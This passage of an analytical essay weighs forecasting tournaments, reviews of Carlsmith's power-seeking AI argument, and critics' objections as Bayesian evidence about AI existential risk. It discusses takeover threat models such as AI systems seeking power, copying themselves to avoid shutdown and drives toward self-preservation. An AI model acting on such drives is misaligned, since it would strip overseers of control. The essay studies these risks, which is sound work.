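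So the sceptics thought that any AI disaster would probably take centuries. They didn't think that powerful AI was impossible, or that it would turn out well. The timing matters for the hinge of history hypothesis. If AI takes over from humans in about 2450, Parfit may be right that the next few centuries are decisive, but MacAskill's bolder claim about people alive today becomes much harder to defend.

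The institute traced the disagreement about this century to differing views on how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for even an advanced system to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These views rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one such as ours arrives, as large mammals did on most continents.

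Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. The institute expected one of its top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 1.2 percentage points. Small figures are to be expected, because people who thought a test would probably bring them round to the other side would already hold a view closer to that side's.

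### The movement as a Bayes factor

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, or from odds of 1:999 to about 1:832. If one person had made this shift because of the discussion, she would have treated the discussion as evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.2. She would have needed a factor of 111 to reach 10%, and 333 to reach 25%, where the concerned group started. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, or from odds of 1:3 to 1:4, which is a factor of 0.75, or 1.33 against a catastrophe.

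All these factors are well below the 3 that MacAskill gave a clinical trial. However, the 1.2 measures at most what eight more weeks added, not how strong the arguments for AI risk are. People who follow the subject closely enough to join such a project have usually heard the main arguments already, so their initial 0.10% would include whatever they had learned from them.

Strictly speaking, group medians don't allow the calculation. Suppose three sceptics start at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and finish at 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%. Two of them have raised their odds at least tenfold, yet the median hasn't moved. Many participants also said that their changes weren't due to arguments made during the project. In the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, people could have been responding to news about AI.

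A survey at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much the choice of average can matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a book talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The book was Soares's own, and he runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this risk. The event lasted about an hour and included the talk, a conversation that raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%, which implies a Bayes factor of 2.3, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a Bayes factor of 1.3. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times.

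Kestin and Soares also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares explanations of the audience's answers. It is good evidence that people moved towards Soares's view more often than away from it, but it is not evidence about whether they were right to do so.

Small probabilities are hard to measure. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Tournament participants are probably less sensitive to wording, but Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how best to ask for forecasts of very unlikely events. The difference between 0.10% and 0.12% in a group of eleven is therefore weak evidence.

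### Why so little convergence

One reader of the institute's summary concluded that the arguments for danger were weak, saying that an argument that fails to move smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome a general distrust of long, complicated arguments about the future. The strength of this inference depends on how readily these people respond to good arguments. Suppose an unsound argument would leave them unmoved 95% of the time. If a sound one would do so only 5% of the time, their lack of response favours "unsound" by 19 to 1. If a sound one would do so half the time, the ratio is less than 2 to 1.

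We don't know which is closer to the truth, but people in such exercises often don't move much on other subjects either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked academics who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. So some stubbornness is normal, even when researchers can collect data on the point in dispute. The institute had also picked its two groups because they disagreed strongly, which makes quick agreement less likely. The sceptics' arguments barely moved the concerned group either, so if failure to persuade shows that an argument is weak, both sides' arguments were weak.

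Differing priors could explain why two reasonable groups reach different conclusions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians with the same priors must hold the same credence if they have common knowledge of one another's conclusions and rationality. The participants didn't start with the same priors, but an argument with a Bayes factor of 10 would still have moved the typical sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, which the study would easily have detected.

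Different priors also can't explain why the groups moved in opposite directions, because the same Bayes factor moves everyone's odds in the same direction. The groups must have learned different things or judged the same things differently. They may well have learned different things, because each group already knew its own side's case and mostly heard new points from the other side.

The Harvard survey supports this. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The more experienced people had probably already taken the arguments into account. Higher starting estimates don't explain the difference, because the groups began with similar ones. The newcomers' response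 doesn't show that the arguments are good, since a convincing case for a false claim would probably have moved them too. They had just heard a persuasive speaker, may have felt some pressure to agree, and had little experience to help them find flaws.

Poor understanding and lack of effort can't be the main reason forecasters converged so little, though participants in the 2022 tournament may have had too little reason to try. Some remember being tired by the time they met the other group, and doubt that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 2023 project fixed several of these problems. Participants spoke on video calls, typically spent dozens of hours on a single topic, and could summarise the other side's arguments well, but they still converged only a little.

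Neither project could solve the deeper problem that no forecaster will be proved wrong about 2100 any time soon. Karger and colleagues suspect that once people no longer expect to be proved wrong, they search for evidence that confirms their views. They point out that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more advanced systems should make forecasts of that kind. The second is better evidence, because people who assume that others share their fears may see less need to defend them.

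Social influence also appears in the 2023 results, where one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This could be sensible, since a well-informed peer's change of mind is evidence. But if everyone waits for others to change their minds first, it can keep the whole group from changing its view.

The most directly supported explanation is that the groups had different standards of evidence. The institute found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Their position is close to MacAskill's complaint that arguments for the hinge lack data. The difference in standards may explain why eight weeks of reading and talking had so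 little effect, since discussion could clarify the arguments but not provide the demonstrations the sceptics wanted.

Readers of the summary disagreed about what this difference means. One asked whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, that looks like special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the sides people had taken. People who expect things to go on as before can point to history, but those who expect a break with history have to explain how it would happen, usually in several steps. That seems right, but the fact that they need such an argument doesn't make it reliable. The institute doesn't know whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't.

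### The forecasts of AI progress by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned how well AI systems would do on difficult tests, and the systems did better than either group had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
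|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column shows how much each result should raise our trust in the experts over the superforecasters as judges of AI progress. Multiplying the four numbers gives about 65, but the results aren't independent, since someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong on all four tests. A factor of 3 to 10 seems more reasonable. That favours the experts, but they were also surprised, and gave the Olympiad result less than a 1 in 10 chance.

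Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more. For example, the median expert predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but a general habit of expecting new technologies to advance quickly would have produced good forecasts about AI and bad ones about climate technology.

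Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This supports the value MacAskill places on trend extrapolation, at least over two or three years. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

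Experts have continued to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In results published in February 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results, including the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after the survey closed, suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

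Superforecasters no longer seem slower than experts to expect advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In the February results, the institute also described superforecasters as the group most optimistic about AI's ability to forecast, expecting it to beat them by 2028. (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that the full report tells a very different story from this summary.)

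### Short-range accuracy and claims about 2100

The 2025 results did not help settle the argument, because the people who forecast well disagreed about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and found no consistent difference between the groups in how likely they thought the catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. You can therefore infer almost nothing about whether someone is worried about AI from how well they forecast the first 38 questions.

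An earlier measure had seemed to favour the sceptics. In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, but the second figure comes from only five people. The two groups were also equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting one another, which may have been easy for a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

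Even a clear link between accuracy and opinion would not have settled the main question. The short-range questions about AI were mostly about how fast it would improve, and someone can be right about that and wrong about what advanced systems will do. The sceptics of 2023 were almost as sure as the concerned group that powerful AI was coming. Forecasters can start from last year's exam score to predict the score two years ahead, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. Forecasts can also become less accurate over longer periods, as Tetlock's 25-year forecasts of national borders did.

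More answers will come in 2030, but some questions can shift opinion much further in one direction than in the other. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The odds that the experts are the better guides on this subject should rise ninefold if he does, but fall by a factor of less than 1.1 (99 ÷ 91) if he doesn't. We wouldn't learn much about the chance of extinction either way, because the two groups disagree about that even assuming such systems exist.

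## Reviews and surveys: how limited outside criticism should count

Nobody can yet check a claim about 2100 against the outcome, so the best protection against bad arguments is critics who find the mistakes. MacAskill complained that the arguments that we live at the hinge of history had faced few critics, especially from outside the community that produced them. Much of the existing criticism concerns AI, and one argument about AI has now had more than thirty reviewers.

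### Criticism of the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel made a similar complaint a year before MacAskill, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director. He said the published case for fearing a civilisation-ending AI accident was mostly *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, plus a handful of shorter pieces. Many people had dismissed that case, he said, but hardly any sceptical experts had written out, point by point, where they thought it went wrong.

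Garfinkel himself began to criticise the standard story of AI risk. In that story, a system first becomes generally capable and then receives a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which it pursues at everyone's expense. In machine learning, researchers usually choose the goal or the feedback first, and the system becomes capable while they shape its behaviour. The story also assumes that human wishes are too subtle for a machine to learn, but researchers had already trained systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, skills that nobody can describe exactly in writing.

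Garfinkel also doubted the case for lock-in. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but he could think of few other choices that had lasted even hundreds. A transformative technology also isn't always a good opportunity to shape the future. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to turn out well for people today could probably have done very little. Garfinkel didn't think his objections were decisive, and he still considered AI safety a promising field, partly because so few people worked in it.

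Garfinkel developed the criticism in an interview of more than two and a half hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020). One of his targets was the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single general intelligence appears suddenly in a world otherwise much like ours. If AI systems instead become more general gradually, people have more time to notice problems and fix them. One listener wrote that the interview had lowered their probability of a very sudden takeoff this century from 10–30% to 5–20%, roughly halving the odds. Their estimate had probably been 50% straight after they read *Superintelligence*.

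The organiser of a reading group on AI safety answered with 80 minutes of video, arguing that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the long written debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He also complained that podcasts are poorly suited to close criticism, since speakers can't qualify every claim carefully or give exact references. The interviewer, Howie Lempel, pointed him to Garfinkel's slides and draft papers, and said he probably wouldn't have time to watch the videos. The organiser admitted that he had seen those documents and set them aside, perhaps wrongly. So even after hours of work on each side, a critic and a defender may not establish whether they are discussing the same argument, whereas mathematicians disputing a proof at least have the same text to refer to.

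Others said the flaws were already known. In the discussion under Garfinkel's *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Wei Dai, who had written about AI risk on the forum LessWrong for years, objected to the suggestion that nobody had noticed them. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He thought a 2018 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had changed many minds about sudden takeoffs, but he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

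He thought that if opinions had shifted a great deal while the evidence had hardly changed, people must have been reasoning badly either before or after the shift. He suspected that they had deferred to one another too much. Another researcher disputed the shift, and thought that most individuals had kept their views while newcomers with different ones joined. But this researcher also remembered excessive deference, with people poring over cryptic remarks by some supposed authority, sometimes without knowing who it was. Criticism was evidently scarce inside the community too, since the same researcher had shared an office for months with colleagues whose views on AI seemed badly wrong and had never discussed the subject with them.

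### The gap in 2025

More than six years after Garfinkel's talk, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, still found hardly any rigorous scholarly work developing the sceptical case, although sceptics often appeared in the media. They reconstructed three popular arguments themselves. The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for some critics' claim that such talk had caused the surge of investment in AI. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about extinction.

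The distraction argument is about where attention should go, so even a sound version of it wouldn't be a reason to think a catastrophe less likely. A great deal of public criticism therefore isn't the kind that MacAskill found missing. Another of the three arguments, that people would have several chances to step in before a disaster, does bear on the probability.

Some academic criticism existed by then. Thorstad objected to the idea of runaway self-improvement and, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to mathematical results that supposedly show AI systems will tend to seek power. The theorems had made the argument easier to criticise because they required exactly stated assumptions.

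Who counts as a competent critic depends on what the dispute is about. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that disagreement over the more basic question of whether AI will transform society at all is mainly about history and technological change, not the technology itself. The three main points of disagreement are whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what course technology takes over the long term. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and by 1909 was predicting that the curve of technological progress would be nearly vertical by 2025. Engineers have no special ability to spot that kind of mistake. If Fisher and Severini are right, historians and philosophers are competent critics too, and a count of sceptical AI researchers omits them. AI researchers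 are still the best judges of whether a training method is likely to give a system unwanted goals.

Many AI researchers don't know the arguments well enough to criticise them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals would all want things like power and self-preservation. Of those who replied, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

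Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, because the people least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence were also the least worried. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Some respondents must also have accepted the idea without knowing its name, since about half agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in their own subject.

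Field also had each participant read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. This counts a little against his explanation, but each passage took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people reached the final questions, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

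### Carlsmith's six premises and their reviewers

The best-documented attempt to get criticism of an argument about AI began in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, where Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst, had drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The paper lays out a complete argument and gives each premise a probability. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true. The third column gives the range among ten of the invited reviewers, leaving out Soares, who grouped the premises differently, and an anonymous computer scientist who may have misread a premise.

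| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 10–90% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 0.1–80% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% | 25% |
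| 5. This ends with nearly all humans permanently disempowered | 40% | 0.5–95% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002–65% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he called the result "highly-unstable", much as MacAskill had described his own credence that we live at the hinge of history. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% a year later.

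*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve reviews that Open Philanthropy invited, along with the reviewers' probabilities. An academic economist wrote another but wouldn't let Carlsmith publish it. The process was fairly light, and the instructions at the top of Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) allowed short answers.

The twelve disagreed enormously. Soares gave a figure above 77% and Thorstad 0.00002%, so Soares's odds were about 17 million times Thorstad's. This gap between two careful readers of the same report is larger than the factor of 10 million that the evidence must supply according to MacAskill's chapter. The median was just under 3%, close to Carlsmith's own figure, but with estimates this spread out, the match could easily be luck.

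Membership of the AI risk community explains only part of the spread in the estimates. The four academic philosophers and the academic computer scientist all gave 12% or less, while the three highest estimates came from people closely involved with AI risk. But Garfinkel and Leopold Aschenbrenner also knew that community well, and they gave 0.4% and 0.5%.

Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, which together account for a factor of 32,000 out of about 230,000. He wanted a stronger case that AI systems would seek power, and Garfinkel had similar doubts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) helps by restating the argument with separate claims that some systems will have misaligned goals and that such systems will seek power, so a critic can accept the first claim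 and reject the second.

Other reviewers thought the report's multi-step format pushed its estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report but called 5% "much too low". He and others worried about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many steps, forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps happened, and avoid giving any step a probability near 100%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complained that the report broke down the path to catastrophe when it could have broken down the path to safety. If safety required four successes, each 70% likely given the ones before, our chance of reaching it would be 24% and the risk 76%. Someone who split the catastrophe into six steps might give a far lower risk without noticing the conflict.

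There is some support for this worry in the estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave the six premises probabilities that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. (Medians needn't multiply exactly, which may account for part of the second gap.) Even so, the format can't explain why two people who both used it reached estimates of 30% and 0.4%.

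Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited the 21 superforecasters. They first worked alone, then questioned one another's views and made final forecasts in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith notes that they gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he did and the last three much lower ones. They thought dangerous systems quite likely but expected people to contain them. He considers the 40% they gave the last premise largely a judgement about ethics, since the premise is that losing power for ever would be a catastrophe. Replacing that 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

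Carlsmith became only somewhat more sceptical as a result. The written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, he wasn't sure how far to trust forecasters on such distant questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He accepted that if higher estimates would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so. The size of the change depends on what he expected. Suppose he thought low estimates were 90% likely if the danger is small and 70% likely if it is large. Seeing them should then cut his odds on a large danger by about a fifth. That is a defensible response to one group of critics, but someone who always says they had already allowed for disagreement can keep making such small changes however many critics appear.

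### What surviving criticism is worth

A simple model shows how much more confident we can be in an argument when critics fail to refute it. Suppose the argument is either sound or fatally flawed. Each competent critic has a 20% chance of exposing a fatal flaw, and nobody refutes a sound argument. If *n* critics work independently, the probability that they all miss a fatal flaw is 0.8ⁿ, so their failure to refute the argument favours soundness by a Bayes factor of 1 ÷ 0.8ⁿ.

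Real critics often share blind spots. In the last column of the table, no one in the group can see half of the flaws, and each critic has a 40% chance of catching each of the others, so a single critic still has a 20% chance of catching a flaw chosen at random.

| Critics survived | Independent critics | Critics with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
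| 10 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 87 | 2.0 |

An argument that nobody has examined gets a factor of 1, so the lack of criticism counts neither for nor against it. Surviving criticism adds support slowly. Even if the critics were all independent, it would take 42 of them to provide, without other evidence, the factor of 11,100 that MacAskill's original prior requires, and 73 to provide the 10 million in his chapter. The hinge hypothesis gains less support than the argument does, because it could be true even if this argument for it fails. If half of the arguments for true hypotheses of this kind were flawed, an argument that survived ten independent critics would give the hypothesis a factor of about 5 instead of 9.

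The last column shows why MacAskill cares about outsiders. Once five insiders have failed to find a flaw, five more with the same blind spot barely raise the combined factor, while five outsiders with an equally large but unrelated blind spot would raise it to 3.4. Deference weakens the evidence further, because ten people who all trust one colleague's judgement count as only one critic.

Readers can also overrate an argument that hasn't been tested. Most textbook arguments have already been through many critics. Suppose half of all convincing-looking arguments are flawed, but only about 10% of those that survive ten independent critics are. A reader used to textbook arguments may trust a new one as much because it reads just as well, even though it has a 50% chance of being flawed. This seems to me the more practical form of MacAskill's complaint.

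 The complaint then applies to the reader's trust in the argument, and leaves the argument itself no weaker than it was.

The reviews of Carlsmith's argument don't fit the model neatly, because none gave a clear verdict on whether the argument had a fatal flaw. The reviewers mostly gave some premise a different probability. If Thorstad's figures were right, the argument would fail, while Soares thought it understated the danger. When critics disagree this much, it would be wrong to say that the argument either survived twelve reviews or was refuted.

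Defenders can also repair an argument after each criticism. Carlsmith deliberately put less weight on extremely rapid progress, self-improving systems and a single actor taking over the world, which feature heavily in the classic story. That is a sensible response to criticism, but critics who examined the old version haven't tested the new one. If people always replace a failed argument with another for the same conclusion, they will always have an unrefuted argument, whether or not the conclusion is true.

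Garfinkel described a warning sign he called "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change. People who lose an argument they relied on should become less confident, at least until they have a new one. By his account many did, since he remembered opinion growing less gloomy in the years before 2020. But if the change came mostly from newcomers, it is weak evidence that the original believers responded to criticism.

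### Why outsiders stay silent

If experts have looked at an argument and thought it too poor to answer, their silence is some evidence against it. Garfinkel said that many AI researchers who had seen a summary of the classic arguments, perhaps most, found them implausible, and he thought people should take this seriously. Some of Field's respondents reacted the same way to what they read, including one who called it "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

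Silence is weak evidence, though, because experts ignore good arguments too. Suppose they ignore 80% of bad arguments on unfashionable subjects and 60% of good ones. Silence then has a Bayes factor of 60 ÷ 80, so it multiplies the odds that the argument is good by 0.75. If experts ignore the subject entirely, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Field found that most of his respondents barely knew a central idea, which suggests that many had never considered the arguments closely enough to reject them.

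Experts also have little to gain from a rebuttal. Careful criticism of a long informal argument can take weeks, and a researcher who thinks the subject silly would rather spend them on something else. Garfinkel noted that non-experts may fear sounding ignorant, and doubters are unlikely to spend years becoming experts in the subject. A careful critic who finds nothing wrong usually has nothing to publish, so the arguments may have survived more scrutiny than the written record shows.

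Paying for reviews solves part of this problem. Open Philanthropy paid for the superforecasters' reviews and published opinions that were unwelcome to people worried about AI. But it had also chosen the first group of reviewers and employed the report's author. Critics may still expect a poor reception. Under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* on LessWrong, one reader reported guffawing at Thorstad's estimate and advised people to practise their calibration. Another replied that very low credences are fine in principle, since anyone choosing among millions of possibilities has to give most of them tiny probabilities, but still found some of the reviewers' numbers ridiculous.

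### Who goes on to study the argument

People who find an argument convincing are much more likely to specialise in its subject. Suppose that 1,000 people read an argument and it convinces 100 of them. Half of those 100 then specialise in the subject, along with 1% of the other 900. The field now has 50 believers and 9 sceptics, so 85% of its specialists accept an argument that convinced only 10% of its readers. A newcomer who defers to the specialists will treat this majority as strong evidence for the argument, even though much of the majority only reflects who chose to join the field.

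Specialists know more, and some of what they know may support the argument. Nobody can tell from their agreement alone how much of it comes from knowledge and how much from selection. The correlation in Field's survey has the same problem. Learning about AI safety may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn about it.

Philosophers who publish against an argument are also self-selected, since they are mostly those who found something wrong with it. A count of papers for and against the argument therefore reflects how motivated each side was to publish as much as how good the argument is.

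One way to reduce this bias is to ask people who didn't choose the subject. The superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report because Good Judgment recruited them, and forecasting companies don't select people for their views on AI. Their 1% estimate is therefore less affected by this bias than the opinions of AI safety specialists or published critics. But being recruited doesn't guarantee effort. Carlsmith wrote that the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament had engaged with the arguments in some depth, but a participant replied that most of them hadn't, and that there was barely any debate in the participant's own subgroup.

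## Case report: the argument that AI will lock in values, 2014 to 2026

When MacAskill complained in 2019 that the arguments for the hinge of history lacked data, trends and mechanisms, he was describing them as they stood then. An argument can gain such support later without anyone changing a word of it. The Value Lock-In view has had twelve years to do so since Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. It combines four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

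- AI will match people at most intellectual work.
- It will then speed up its own development.
- Its goals may diverge from those its makers intended.
- Whoever or whatever controls it could keep their values in force for a very long time.

### Whether AI will match people

In 2014 Bostrom had hardly any measurements to show that AI would match people. He argued that engineers should eventually be able to produce human-level intelligence because evolution had done so without foresight, and he cited surveys of researchers. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) reports that in one survey, which Bostrom ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, the typical leading AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

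Two long series of measurements now track what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, many of them in software, and defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about eight doublings in three years. The research group Epoch AI combines scores on more than 40 tests into an index (Jack Clark, *Import AI 458*, 2026). GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

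These are data and trends of the kind MacAskill asked for, but they are easy to overinterpret. A time horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a system can do any job that takes a person two working days. METR (2026) notes that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involved going back and forth with a person. METR also considered figures above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Epoch's index has an arbitrary scale, so no score on it means "as good as a person", and the trend can't show how much more AI must improve to match one.

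In November 2026 METR revised its measurements to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidently nobody yet has an AI system that can judge arguments like Bostrom's, though it would be a welcome source of outside criticism.

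Companies have also begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. So these agents succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, whereas Mythos Preview had managed at least 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier. The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI had to estimate the human hours, but the gap is large.

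In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that it is also growing. He criticises benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, and finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement. Its agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at that level of reliability must have at least roughly doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have made it 3.4 times as long, but the published figures are too coarse to show whether it was.

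This disagreement is about how quickly AI is catching up with people and on which tasks. Both sides have data, which nobody had in 2014.

### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Bostrom modeled the speed of AI progress as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with the system's intelligence, and progress accelerates. In one version of the model, as Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom had no data from which to estimate the model's numbers.

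Thorstad thinks a prediction of growth like this is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. People have wrongly extrapolated accelerating trends before. A well-known 1960 model of population growth implied an infinite population by 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity from 1971 to 2014, but the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteenfold. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement.

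Whether it becomes large enough to prevent an explosion depends on how steep the decline is. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and each doubling of their ability doubles the research they get through in a month. Suppose also that each doubling takes *d* times as much research as the one before. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *d* ÷ 2

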